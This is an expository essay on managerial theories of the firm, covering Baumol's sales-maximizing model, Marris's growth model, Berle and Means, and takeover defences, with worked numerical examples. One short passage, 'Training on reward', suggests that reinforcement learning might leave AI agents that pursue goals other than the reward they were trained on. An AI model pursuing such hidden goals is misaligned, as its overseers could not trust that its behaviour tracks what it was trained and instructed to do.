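# Managerial theories of the firm and the survival of organizations that pursue proxies for profit

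## What does it mean for a firm to maximize profit?

Managerial theories of the firm are economic models of companies whose managers pursue something other than the highest profit, such as larger sales, faster growth, a bigger staff or prestige. Economists built most of them in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when William Baumol, Robin Marris, Oliver Williamson and others challenged the textbook assumption that a firm sets its output and prices to earn as much as it can. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, identifies three points these theories share: owning a large company does not necessarily bring control of it, the managers who control it may have interests of their own, and so the company may pursue something other than profit. The usual objection is that competition will remove companies run in this way. Economists have debated this objection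 since at least 1950, partly because "maximizing profit" can mean several things.

### Revenue, cost and profit

A firm's revenue is the price of its product multiplied by the quantity it sells. Profit is revenue minus cost, so it depends on what counts as a cost. OpenStax's *Explicit and Implicit Costs, and Accounting and Economic Profit* gives the example of a lawyer who expects to take in $200,000 a year from her own practice and pay $85,000 for an office and a clerk, which leaves an accounting profit of $115,000. To open the practice, she must give up a job that pays $125,000. Economic profit counts that lost salary as a cost, so hers is minus $10,000. Economists who write about profit and survival usually mean economic profit. A firm with zero economic profit earns its owners what their money and time would earn elsewhere, which economists call a normal return.

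A firm's profit is highest at the output where marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit, equals marginal cost, the extra cost of making it. Another unit adds to profit while marginal revenue is larger and reduces profit once marginal cost is larger. If R(q) and C(q) are revenue and cost at output q, profit is R(q) − C(q), and at its peak R′(q) = C′(q).

The figures below, from OpenStax's *How a Profit-Maximizing Monopoly Chooses Output and Price*, describe an imaginary drug maker with no competitors.

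| Units | Price ($) | Revenue ($) | Cost ($) | Marginal revenue ($) | Marginal cost ($) | Profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 775 | 1,000 | 275 | 1,425 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 225 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 3,600 | 1,250 | 600 | 250 | 2,350 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,650 | 400 | 400 | 2,350 |
| 6 | 700 | 4,200 | 2,500 | 200 | 850 | 1,700 |
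| 7 | 600 | 4,200 | 4,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 6,400 | −200 | 2,400 | −2,400 |

To sell more, this firm has to lower its price on everything it sells. The sixth unit brings in $700, but the firm gets $100 less for each of the other five, so revenue rises by only $200 while cost rises by $850. Profit is highest at four or five units, since the fifth adds as much to cost as to revenue. Revenue is highest at six or seven units.

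Suppose the owners will keep the firm open as long as its economic profit is not negative. It can earn at most $2,350 and needs at least zero, so its slack is $2,350. A manager who wants to ship as many pills as possible can make seven units, earn $200 and stay in business. In a competitive market the same manager would have much less slack, since new firms would enter and push the price down until even the most profitable output earned little more than a normal return.

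Profits also arrive over many years, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar can earn interest. To find the present value of a stream of profits, economists divide the profit expected t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the interest rate, and add up the results. OpenStax's *Present Discounted Value* takes a company that expects $15 million now, $20 million in one year and $25 million in two. At 15%, those profits have a present value of 15 + 17.4 + 18.9, or $51.3 million, compared with an undiscounted total of $60 million. Economists who say a firm maximizes profit over time normally mean that it maximizes this present value. A manager who cuts research to improve this year's accounts may lower the present value of the firm's profits.

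Nobody knows future profits, though, and the economist Armen Alchian (1950) considered this a serious difficulty. Any action open to a firm has a range of possible results. One action might have a higher average profit but a wide spread of gains and losses, while another has a lower average and a narrow spread. Alchian wrote that it is nonsensical to ask which of them is "the maximum." One can ask which range of outcomes somebody would prefer, but the answer depends on that person's attitude to risk as well as on the profits.

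### Owners and managers

In a family shop the same person makes the decisions and keeps the profit, but in a large company shareholders own the firm and hired managers run it. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this division famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They wrote that an investor in a modern corporation hands over so much to the people in control that he may end up "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

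The statistics behind the book came from Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Means distinguished an interest in a business, meaning an expectation of benefiting from it, from power over it. The word "owner" had covered both. When a child inherits a firm, for example, the child has the interest and the guardian has the power. Means reasoned that, for practical purposes, whoever can choose the board of directors controls the firm. He classified the 200 largest American nonfinancial corporations at the end of 1929 and judged that managers ultimately controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's combined wealth. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, the top twenty together had 2.7%, and no director or officer was among the twenty.

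Such managers keep control through the way shareholders elect directors. A small shareholder can ignore the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that makes no difference, or sign the vote over to a proxy committee. The existing management picks the committee that elects the directors, so managers can in effect appoint their own successors. Large shareholders can sometimes remove them. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5% of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, forced out its chairman after an expensive campaign for the support of the other shareholders.

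Means admitted that much of his classification rested on careful guesses, and later scholars have criticized it more strongly. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, notes that only 88 of the 200 companies counted as management-controlled, and that Berle and Means had direct evidence for just 21 of them. A federal committee with legal powers to collect data reported in 1940 that only 61 of the 200 largest had no centre of ownership control. So Berle and Means were early, but the pattern they described had become normal among large American companies by the 1950s and has largely lasted. In 2016 only 7% of the companies in the S&P 1500 share index had a controlling shareholder or group. Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions now hold most of the shares and could in theory act together against managers, but Cheffins finds that they usually stay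 passive.

### The dispute as Machlup described it

This separation gives managers the opportunity to pursue goals other than profit, but they may not take it. *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967) describes three possible views. The first is that managers mix other goals with profit where owners would not. The second is that owners, especially rich ones, indulge themselves, while managers identify with the business and pursue only profit. The third is that managers indulge themselves but, because they are trained professionals, still make more profit than the owners could.

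Machlup was looking back on a dispute of 1946–47 in which he had played a leading part. His opponents, including Richard Lester, had attacked marginalism, the analysis of firms by marginal revenue and marginal cost, partly on the grounds that real businessmen do not and cannot make such calculations. Machlup replied with the analogy of a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist would describe the manoeuvre using the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the available acceleration, but the driver just sizes up the situation and goes. The theory is meant to answer questions such as whether traffic will slow down in fog, not to predict what one particular driver will do.

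Machlup likewise treated the firm in price theory as a link in an explanation that runs from a change such as a rise in wages to a change in prices. An economist can use it to predict which way cotton prices will move when wages rise, but not what price a given corporation will charge.

By the time of Machlup's address, the marginalists had two sets of rivals. Behavioural theorists such as Richard Cyert and James March wanted to observe how companies actually reach decisions. They described the firm as a coalition of people who bargain over five goals (production, inventory, sales, market share and profit) and revise them as results come in. Managerial theorists kept the mathematics of maximization but changed what the firm maximizes. Baumol, for example, had firms maximize sales subject to a minimum profit. Machlup regarded this as a marriage of marginalism and managerialism. He was less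 impressed by Herbert Simon's idea that managers settle for a satisfactory result. He objected that if every firm is already satisfied, we cannot tell whether cheaper credit will lead any of them to borrow more.

He judged the newer theories mainly by whether their realism changed any predictions. He listed twelve reasons why managers might fall short of the highest profit, including love of leisure, reluctance to upset colleagues, desire for prestige and a wish to serve society. He then asked whether any of these would reverse a competitive industry's response to a change in conditions. When a government raises the tariff on competing imports, domestic firms earn more, and their managers may take more time off for golf. Output will still rise, though somewhat less than if the managers had kept working as much.

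Machlup's defence of the simple profit-maximizing model is good, but it supports only a limited claim, as he said himself. The model suits cases with many firms, where the economist wants to know only whether prices or quantities will rise or fall after a specified change. For particular firms, and for numerical answers, he thought the managerial models more suitable. The simple model doesn't help explain what the managers of surviving companies are trying to achieve, because Machlup's defence makes their aims irrelevant.

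Machlup's account of competition also has a weakness. He called competition effective when it keeps pushing profits down to the lowest tolerable level, and he conceded that this defines competition by its result. Under that definition, it is nearly a truism that firms facing effective competition must seek the highest profit, since anything less would be a loss. How many firms face such competition is a factual question, and Machlup believed that a great many do not.

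### Three claims about profit

The dispute involves three separate claims. The first is that managers try to maximize profit. The second, called as-if maximization, is that firms act as a profit maximizer would, whatever their managers intend. The third is that the firms that survive are the ones that act this way.

Trying to maximize profit, actually maximizing it and surviving do not guarantee one another. The manager of the drug company could care only about profit but misjudge demand and make seven units instead of the profit-maximizing five. A different manager could make five without considering profit, because the factory has no room for a sixth. Without competitors, both firms would survive.

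Alchian's paper is the classic argument that survival can matter even when firms' aims do not. He wrote that the reasoning or motive behind a firm's success makes no difference: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors", a passage that Blume and Easley (2007) quote at the head of their survey, *Market Competition and Selection*. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as holding that firms cannot really operate as rational maximizers, but that economists may model them as if they did because the market favours firms that happen to fit the model. But Alchian's test was positive profit, and he said expressly that it was not maximum profit. The drug maker passes this test at any output from one unit to seven. His test leads to as-if maximization only if competition is strong enough to remove the gap between positive and maximum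 profit, which is roughly what Milton Friedman assumed when he argued that competition leaves only firms that act like maximizers.

### Selection and incentives

Competition can change which firms exist, through selection, and what a given manager does, through incentives. Machlup's argument was mostly about incentives. He argued that managers whose firm earns too little will sooner or later lose income themselves, so heavy competition aligns their interests with the owners'. He concluded that a manager's freedom depends mainly on not having to worry about earnings, and much less on being beyond the shareholders' control.

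The difference can be hard to see from outside. Suppose there are twenty drug makers like the one in the table, each alone in its own town. Ten make five units and ten make seven. All of them must now pay a new licence fee of $2,000. The fee does not alter marginal revenue or marginal cost, so the best output does not change, but only firms making three, four or five units can now cover their costs. If managers never adjust their output, the ten larger producers close, and average output among the firms still open falls from six units to five. If the managers of those ten instead foresee the loss and cut back to five, average output falls by the same amount and no firm closes.

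When the government drops the fee, the two histories lead to different outputs. Managers who cut back under pressure still prefer higher volume, so they return to seven units. Where the larger producers have closed, the survivors continue to produce five. But the survivors may have different reasons for producing five. One manager may have calculated that it is the most profitable output, while another may stop there because the factory is full or because the previous manager did. Both survived the fee because they earned the same profit, whatever their reasons. If demand doubles, the manager who calculates will build a larger factory, but the one who follows habit will not.

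### Training on reward

Something similar may happen in reinforcement learning, a method of training artificial intelligence systems. An agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that came before high reward more likely and behaviour that came before low reward less likely. Repeating this many times produces a policy, the agent's mapping from situations to actions. Training responds to what the agent does and the score that follows, much as the licence fee affected firms only through what they earned. If selection on profit can leave firms whose managers want something else, selection on reward might leave agents that pursue something other than reward.

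## How does a firm that maximizes sales behave?

William Baumol published the best-known managerial model in 1958 and developed it the next year in his book *Business Behavior, Value and Growth*. In the model, a large company tries to maximize its sales, measured in revenue rather than units, without letting profit fall below some minimum. Baumol was writing about oligopolies, which are markets with only a few large sellers.

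In *On the Theory of Oligopoly* (1958), Baumol wrote that his model "does not pretend to generality" and that it seemed to fit his own "rather spotty observation" of American businesses. The model leaves out the moves and countermoves between rivals that game theorists study.

### Why managers might care about sales

Baumol gave two kinds of reason for pursuing sales. First, a company whose sales fall loses market power, and its customers, retailers and suppliers of capital may turn away from it. Second, managers gain personally from size, because their pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on how big the company is than on how much profit it makes. An owner who wanted only profit would also worry about falling sales, since a company that loses its retailers will earn less later, but would have no such reason to want the manager to have a higher salary or a larger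 staff.

The minimum profit seems to have entered the model during an exchange of letters with the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith, which Chirat found in Galbraith's archives. In 1957 Galbraith had argued that oligopolists prefer stable prices to the highest immediate profit, so they often don't raise prices when demand rises. This leaves them some profit in reserve, which he called "unliquidated monopoly gains", and they draw on it by raising prices when wages go up. Galbraith thought this explained why steel prices had risen even though supply exceeded demand.

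Baumol asked for a copy of the paper and in January 1958 sent Galbraith a draft of his own. He agreed that oligopolists do not normally charge the price that maximizes profit, but objected that Galbraith had explained only why prices stay still, not what determines their level. He proposed instead that managers maximize sales. Galbraith replied that the draft contained "a major contradiction", because it assumed that managers were guided by sales when they set prices and by profits when they decided how much to invest. Four days later Baumol conceded that sales and profits "cannot both be more important than the other" and that the compromise varied from firm to firm. The best generalization he could offer was that firms maximize sales as long as profit stays above an acceptable minimum.

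Chirat concludes that these letters largely explain how Baumol framed his model. The dates are consistent with this, since Baumol wrote the chapters on sales maximization about two months before he sent the book to the publisher. However, the draft he sent to Galbraith already contained the idea that managers maximize sales, so the letters probably had more influence on the compromise with profit than on that idea.

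### A worked example

Suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $40 to make, and fixed costs are $100. The firm's revenue is 100Q − Q² and its profit is 60Q − Q² − 100. A firm that maximizes profit sells 30 units at $70 each, for revenue of $2,100 and a profit of $800.

Now suppose the manager wants to maximize revenue, and the owners insist on a profit of at least $700. Revenue peaks at 50 units, but profit at that output would be only $400. The firm earns exactly $700 at 20 units and at 40 units, and the manager picks 40 because it brings in more revenue. The price falls to $60 and revenue rises to $2,400.

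The size of the difference depends on the slack. Profit in this example equals 800 − (Q − 30)², so it falls by the square of the distance from 30 units. The manager can therefore sell 30 units plus the square root of the slack, and will do so up to the 50 units at which revenue peaks. A small loss of profit allows a proportionally larger rise in output. When the owners give up $100, an eighth of the best possible profit, output rises by a third. If the slack were $1, the manager could still sell 31 units.

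Suppose next that the firm's rent goes up, which raises its fixed costs but not the cost of making another unit. The owners still want $700.

| Fixed cost ($) | Best attainable profit ($) | Slack ($) | Profit maximizer | Sales maximizer | Sales maximizer's revenue ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 100 | 30 units at $70 | 40 units at $60 | 2,400 |
| 150 | 750 | 50 | 30 units at $70 | 37.1 units at $62.90 | 2,333 |
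| 200 | 700 | 0 | 30 units at $70 | 30 units at $70 | 2,100 |

The profit maximizer pays the extra rent and changes nothing, just as the licence fee did not change the drug makers' best output. The sales maximizer would earn only $650 if it kept selling 40 units, less than the $700 its owners require, so it cuts output to about 37 and raises its price. A tax on profits has a similar effect. If the government takes 10% and the owners still want $700 after tax, a sales maximizer with fixed costs of $100 cuts its output to about 35 units, while the profit maximizer stays at 30.

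Baumol used this reasoning to explain how oligopolists can pass a rise in overheads on to their customers. A profit maximizer already charges its most profitable price, so raising it would reduce profit. A sales maximizer has what Baumol called a "reserve of unclaimed profits", much like Galbraith's unliquidated gains, which it can draw on by raising its price. Doing so reduces sales, a point Baumol stressed more than Galbraith had.

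When fixed costs reach $200, the best attainable profit equals the minimum, so both firms sell 30 units. Someone who watched them only in that year could not tell which manager wanted revenue. If the rent fell again, the profit maximizer would stay at 30 units and the sales maximizer would go back to 40. The managers' aims lead to different outputs only when the best attainable profit exceeds the minimum. If fixed costs rise above $200, no output earns the minimum. On the usual reading of the model, the sales maximizer then puts profit first until the minimum is back in reach, so it would still sell 30 units.

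### Advertising

A manager can turn spare profit into sales by raising output, but only up to a point. If the owners in the example required only $300 in profit, the manager would sell 50 units and earn $400, leaving $100 to spare, because selling a 51st unit would reduce revenue. Baumol assumed that more advertising always increases revenue, so the manager would spend the spare profit on advertising until profit fell to exactly the minimum.

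Haveman and De Bartolo (1968), in *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model*, gave a general statement of this version. Let D(x, a) be the price at which the firm can sell x units after a units of advertising, C(x) the cost of production, A(a) the cost of advertising and π the minimum profit. The firm chooses x and a to maximize its revenue, R = x·D(x, a), subject to

R − C(x) − A(a) ≥ π.

At the solution, the last dollar spent on production and the last dollar spent on advertising bring in the same revenue:

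(∂R/∂x) / C′(x) = (∂R/∂a) / A′(a).

For a profit maximizer, both sides equal one, because it stops spending when another dollar brings in only a dollar. For a sales maximizer that has to give up revenue to meet the minimum profit, both sides are less than one. In the example, making one more unit than 40 would add $20 to the sales maximizer's revenue and $40 to its costs, so the last dollar it spends on production brings in 50 cents. It will therefore buy any advertising that brings in more than 50 cents on the dollar.

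Haveman and De Bartolo were correcting a 1964 article by R. L. Sandmeyer, in which a firm produces up to the peak of its revenue curve and spends whatever is left on advertising. This maximizes revenue only if extra units cost nothing to make. If they cost something, the manager can raise more revenue by skipping the last few units before the peak, which bring in hardly any, and spending the money on advertising. The firm then produces less, charges more, advertises more and earns more revenue than Sandmeyer's. So the low price in the simple example depends partly on the firm having no way to advertise.

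### Growth instead of size

In *On the Theory of Expansion of the Firm* (1962), Baumol changed the firm's objective from maximizing the level of sales to maximizing the growth rate of sales. He observed that anyone who talks to executives may come to believe that growth is their main preoccupation. "A stationary optimum would doubtless be abhorrent to the captains of industry," he wrote.

In the 1958 model the manager earns the minimum profit because other people require it, but in the 1962 model the manager needs profit to pay for expansion. Baumol called profit in this role an "instrumental variable". A manager who sells 40 units this year instead of 30 has $100 less to invest in next year's capacity. As Machlup pointed out, the pursuit of growth therefore limits itself, since a firm that gives up too much profit cannot finance the investment growth requires. The new role of profit also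 partly answers Galbraith's complaint about a contradiction, because managers who want growth will look at profits when they decide how much to invest, even though they do not want profit for its own sake.

Something must still limit such a firm's growth. John Williamson (1972), in *Profit, Growth and Sales Maximization*, reports that economists had largely discredited the idea of a best size for a firm, and that they usually took the limit to be the cost of expansion itself. Robin Marris built his theory of the growing firm around a similar limit.

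### Where does the minimum come from?

Baumol's first model takes the minimum profit as given. Machlup thought that every managerial aim needs such a limit, because managers cannot keep enriching themselves for long if they completely disregard the shareholders, who must receive at least a minimum of dividends, capital gains or both. But he also asked over what period profits have to be satisfactory. Galbraith, who adopted a version of Baumol's model in *The New Industrial State* (1967), based the minimum on the managers' independence. He argued that low earnings or losses invite outsiders to interfere, while earnings above a certain level add little or nothing to the managers' autonomy.

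These accounts could imply quite different minimums. In the example, a sales maximizer will sell anywhere from 30 to 50 units, depending on the minimum, so an economist who sees a firm selling 37 units can always find a minimum that fits.

The predictions about change have the same weakness. The sales maximizer cut its output when the rent rose because the owners still wanted $700. If they had accepted $650, on the grounds that the higher rent was not the manager's fault, the firm would have gone on selling 40 units. Machlup credited the model with explaining why some firms had not reacted to increases in their costs. It does explain this if the minimum profit is low. With a minimum of $300 and no advertising, the sales maximizer sells 50 units whether each one costs $40 or $41 to make, while a profit maximizer would cut back slightly. But the model explains how firms pass on their overheads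 only if the minimum is high enough to restrict sales. Without independent evidence of the minimum, the model is consistent both with a firm that raises its price when costs go up and with one that does not.

The minimum profit also matters when there are several sellers. Clarke (1984), in *A Note on Revenue-Maximising Oligopoly*, found that adding more firms like Baumol's to a market raises the price, whereas adding profit maximizers lowers it. The example suggests a reason. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of $100 and owners who require a profit of at least $200. A single sales maximizer sells 50 units at $50. If there are two, each taking the other's output as given, customers have to cover two sets of fixed costs and two minimum profits, and together the firms sell about 47 units at about $53. If the firms maximized profit instead, adding the second would lower the price from $70 to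 $60.

### Could it all be long-run profit?

A firm that sells 40 units may still be maximizing long-run profit, because the ten extra units may win customers who will come back. At an interest rate of 15%, giving up $100 now is worthwhile if it adds more than $115 to next year's profit. Galbraith made a related point in a second letter to Baumol, arguing that companies raise prices after a wage increase because doing so then does not endanger their long-run profits.

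Low prices, heavy advertising and constant talk of market share are all consistent with a patient profit maximizer, which is a strong objection to most of the evidence for sales maximization. A firm's response to fixed costs is better evidence. A higher rent does not change what a returning customer is worth, so a patient profit maximizer should keep selling 40 units, while Baumol's firm should cut back. But a patient firm that is short of cash might also have to raise its price.

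In 1962 the economist William Shepherd argued that a sales maximizer and a profit maximizer might charge the same price even with plenty of slack. Oligopolists may believe that their rivals will match a price cut but ignore a price rise. A firm in this position gains few customers by cutting its price, so its revenue may fall, and it loses many by raising it. If the difference is large enough, the same price maximizes both revenue and profit, although the sales maximizer could still spend its spare profit on advertising.

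### Early tests

Economists soon tried to test the hypothesis statistically. Hall (1967) examined it empirically in *Sales revenue maximization*, and Waverman (1968) returned to the subject in the same journal with *Sales revenue maximization: a note*. In 1974 Harold Demsetz used a statistical test to challenge the hypothesis as Baumol and Galbraith had stated it.

These tests did not settle the question. *Production theory with profit-constrained revenue-maximization* (1988) provides a complete analysis of how Baumol's firm responds to changed conditions, but the predictions depend on the minimum profit, which no company publishes. Economists could estimate the minimum, perhaps from what similar firms earn, but checking whether firms above it go on to expand their sales would not clearly identify the sales maximizers. In the version of the model with advertising, a sales maximizer that has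 finished adjusting earns exactly the minimum, so a firm that appears to earn more may be a profit maximizer, may still be adjusting, or may have owners who want more than the economist assumed. Profit maximizers also tend to expand after good years, because high profits often mean that there are more good investments to make.

Another approach, which does not require knowing the minimum, is to compare firms run for their owners with firms run for their managers. In the doctoral dissertation *A Test of the Entrepreneurial vs. Managerial Hypothesis*, Ware modelled the two types with different aims and looked for systematic differences in their behaviour. If the two groups turn out to be similar, the result is hard to interpret, because their managers may want the same things, or may want different things but have too little slack to act on them.

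Brown and Revankar (1971), in *A Generalized Theory of the Firm*, dropped the strict minimum profit. In their model, managers value both profit and revenue, and the economist estimates the weight on each. This is closer to what Baumol told Galbraith about compromises that vary from firm to firm, but it weakens the test based on fixed costs. In the example, a manager who values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of profit, and who has no minimum profit to meet, would sell 40 units, as Baumol's sales maximizer does, and would still sell 40 if the rent rose by $50. So if a firm's output does not respond to its fixed costs, an economist cannot conclude that its managers want only profit.

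## What limits a firm that maximizes growth?

Baumol's sales maximizer makes a single product, so it can turn spare profit into revenue only by selling more of that product or advertising it. Most large companies can also put the money into a new product, which may add to revenue without reducing profit. The British economist Robin Marris built his theory around companies that keep expanding in this way. In *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (1963), managers choose a growth rate that the company can keep up for years, and Marris asks what would stop them from choosing a higher one.

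Like Baumol, Marris assumed that managers gain personally from size. He also thought that managers seldom move between companies, so those who want to run a bigger company usually do it by expanding their own. But they also want to keep their jobs. *Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981) gives two ways of balancing these aims. Managers may expand the company as fast as they can without putting its survival at risk, or they may accept a lower chance of survival in return for faster growth.

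The economist Robert Solow pointed out that a small company can grow at a high rate more easily than a large one, so a manager who cared only about the growth rate might begin by selling off half the business. Companies rarely do this, which suggests that most managers probably want growth because it makes the company larger.

### Customers and capital

A company that sticks to the same products eventually runs out of new customers. To keep growing it has to diversify, either by inventing products or by copying other companies' products. Both become harder as the pace rises. A management team can supervise only so many launches at once, and it takes time to train new members, an idea that Marris took from the economist Edith Penrose. A company that diversifies faster therefore launches more failures. Copying also provokes the existing sellers, who fight for their share of the market. The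 growing company spends more on research and advertising and accepts lower margins, so its annual profit per dollar of assets declines.

Suppose the profit rate is p(g) = 0.15 − 10g², where g is the growth rate. A company that does not grow earns 15 cents on each dollar of assets, one that grows at 3% earns 14.1 cents, and one that grows at 6% earns 11.4 cents. This invented formula leaves out the first part of Marris's curve, where a little growth raises the profit rate because it stimulates the managers and the easiest opportunities come first.

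The company must also pay for new factories, inventory and offices. A company with $100 million of assets growing at 6% needs $6 million of new capital this year, and its profit is $11.4 million. If managers retain half the profit every year, capital grows at half the profit rate, which matches the growth of demand at 5.8%. If they retain a quarter, the two match at about 3.5%. Retaining all of it gives 8.2%, the fastest growth the company can sustain without outside money.

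Raising outside money does not remove the limit on growth. A heavily indebted company can fail after one bad year, and its managers would lose their jobs. New shares cost the existing shareholders about as much as retained profit does, because the buyers receive part of all future dividends. Marris (1964), in *‘Supply’*, added that investors generally require a higher return the more capital a company asks for in a given period. He therefore treated retained profit, with some debt, as the main source of finance.

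Managers have good reason to keep capital and demand growing at the same rate. If capital grows faster, the company has idle cash or plant, which lowers its return. If demand grows faster, the company runs short of cash. In *Marris's Model of the Managerial Enterprise*, Koutsoyiannis (1975) writes that the two constraints on balanced growth are the management team's skills and the financial caution of managers who want safe jobs.

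The model's weakest part is that it treats one company at a time. If total demand in an economy grows by 3% a year, a few companies can grow at 6%, but they cannot all do so for long. The profit a company must give up to grow depends on how hard its rivals are trying to grow, but Marris held the relationship between growth and profit fixed.

### The valuation ratio

Managers who wanted only growth would hold back all the profit and grow at 8.2%. Marris argued that the stock market would stop them sooner. He valued a company's shares at the present value of its future dividends. On each dollar of assets the company earns p and puts g into new assets, which leaves a dividend of p − g. The dividend grows at the rate g, and shareholders discount it at a rate i, the return they could earn on other shares with similar risk. The present value of such a stream is the next dividend divided by i −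 g, so each dollar of assets has a stock-market value of

v = (p − g) / (i − g).

The valuation ratio is the company's stock-market value divided by the value of its assets. With a discount rate of 10%, the example gives these figures.

| Growth rate | Profit per $100 of assets ($) | Dividend per $100 of assets ($) | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.50 |
| 2% | 14.6 | 12.6 | 1.58 |
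| 3% | 14.1 | 11.1 | 1.59 |
| 4% | 13.4 | 9.4 | 1.57 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1.50 |
| 6% | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.35 |
| 7% | 10.1 | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 8% | 8.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Shareholders do best when the firm grows at about 3%. Growing at 3% instead of 2% costs them 1.5 cents of dividend on each dollar of assets and gives them an extra cent of assets, which the market values at nearly 1.6 cents. Growing at 4% instead of 3% costs them 1.7 cents for an extra cent of assets that is still worth nearly 1.6 cents.

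If managers go on to 6%, the company's assets are worth more under a different policy than under theirs. *Economic Theory and Merger Behaviour* (Cleasby, 1982) quotes Marris's account of how this can lead to a takeover. A raider, an outsider who tries to buy control of the company, estimates what the assets would be worth under his own policy. A takeover is likely when the most optimistic raider's valuation is higher than the market's.

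A raid costs money, though, because the raider has to borrow, pay more than the market price and reorganize the company afterwards. Suppose these costs come to 24 cents per dollar of assets. A raider who would run the company for its shareholders can raise its valuation ratio to 1.59, so he will act only if the ratio is below 1.35. Managers can therefore grow the company at 6%, twice as fast as shareholders would choose, and the shareholders lose about 15% of the value of their shares.

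Much of the extra growth lowers the ratio only slightly. Going from 3% to 5% reduces it from 1.59 to 1.50, because the ratio, like the profit of Baumol's firm, changes little near its peak. The threat of takeover also gives managers no reason to grow. A company that never expands has a ratio of 1.50, so a manager who disliked change would be as safe from this raider as one who grew the company at 5%.

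Over twenty years, the company growing at 6% a year multiplies its assets by 3.2, while one growing at 3% multiplies them by 1.8. The faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the economy if the stock market does not remove it, even though shareholders value each dollar of its assets less.

### Shareholders who hold out

In Marris's account, a raider needs only to see a profit in buying the company. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argued that the shareholders themselves may take that profit away. They showed that a company with many small shareholders need not attract a takeover bid when its managers neglect those shareholders' interests, contrary to what economists commonly thought.

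Suppose the company growing at 6% has $100 million of assets and a million shares. Each share sells for $135 and would be worth $159 if the company grew at 3%. A raider offers $145 a share on condition that he gets a majority. Somebody with a hundred shares can reason that her decision will not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds without her, the shares she kept will be worth $159 each. If it fails, she will still have her shares whether or not she accepted the offer. She is better off refusing, and so is every other small shareholder, so the bid fails. The raider could succeed by offering $159, but then the whole gain would go to the shareholders and he would lose what he spent on the bid, so he does not bid and the managers avoid a takeover.

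Grossman and Hart propose that owners protect themselves from their managers by writing rules into the company's charter that let a successful raider exclude the remaining shareholders from part of the gain. For example, the charter might let the raider sell some of the company's property cheaply to another business he owns. If this reduced the value of a share from $159 to $144, shareholders would accept an offer of $145.

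Holding out can also defeat a campaign to replace the directors by a vote. When Rockefeller fought the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, he paid for a contest that benefited every shareholder. *Activism and Takeovers* points out that buying the shares before improving the company seemed to avoid this problem, until Grossman and Hart found the same problem in takeovers.

Later economists narrowed the result. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* notes that Grossman and Hart considered only bids whose outcome everyone can predict. Suppose the raider promises to buy whatever shares he receives at $145, even if he does not get control. The small shareholder should sell if she is sure the bid will fail, because her shares will otherwise be worth $135, and keep her shares if she is sure it will succeed. She is indifferent when she thinks the bid has about a 42% chance of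 succeeding, so such a bid can succeed some of the time and may be worth making.

Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus*, showed that the free-rider problem in takeovers also depends on each shareholder having an equal, indivisible holding. If holdings are large and can differ in size, a raider can keep a significant part of the gain. A pension fund with 10% of the shares cannot assume that a bid will succeed without it. This matters more now than when Berle and Means were writing, because institutions own most of the shares in large American companies.

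Holding out does not prevent all takeovers. By the late 1950s, takeovers were the most common way for a quoted British company to disappear, according to research by the Cambridge economist Ajit Singh. Grossman and Hart's argument better explains why raids cost more than they seem to. That extra cost would put the raiders' threshold below 1.35 and the managers' highest safe growth rate above 6%.

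### Size and other defences

Singh also found that, among several hundred British companies, the largest were much less likely to be acquired. He concluded that the best way for an unprofitable company to avoid a takeover was to grow, and that the fastest way to grow might be to take over another company, a result he recognized as perverse. *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) reviews his research and the British studies that followed.

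Dickerson and colleagues later found in British data that acquiring companies were 27% less likely to become takeover targets in 1948–70, and 32% less likely in 1975–90, mainly because they had become bigger. This changes the trade-off in Marris's model. Fast growth lowers the valuation ratio, which invites a takeover, but each year of growth also makes the company harder to buy.

Some evidence supports Marris, who thought that managers hold back profit at their own risk. In an earlier study of 2,839 British companies, Dickerson and colleagues estimated that paying out an extra pound in dividends protected managers more than investing it, even after allowing for how much the investment would enlarge the firm. Paying the dividend is probably safer for a manager this year, but a series of acquisitions may offer more protection in the long run.

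Managers have other defences. Morck et al., in *Management ownership and market valuation*, cite a 1979 report that no company whose insiders owned more than 30% of the shares had ever been taken over against its managers' wishes. *Management entrenchment* describes managers who make themselves expensive to replace by choosing investments that depend on their own skills. For example, a chief executive might expand in an industry they know well, even if better opportunities lie elsewhere.

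Takeover law also affects how far managers can pursue growth. American courts have upheld directors' right to reject a bid they consider too low, and in the 1980s many states passed laws that made hostile bids even harder. Britain's City Code on Takeovers, by contrast, discourages managers from obstructing a bid without shareholders' approval. Managers with the same aims and profits would therefore have more room to grow their firms in the United States than in Britain.

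### Which companies did raiders buy?

Firms that fall victim to their managers' excessive pursuit of growth should have recognizable features. According to Cleasby, Marris's theory predicts that these include fast growth, low profits, heavy debt, little cash, a low payout to shareholders and a low valuation ratio.

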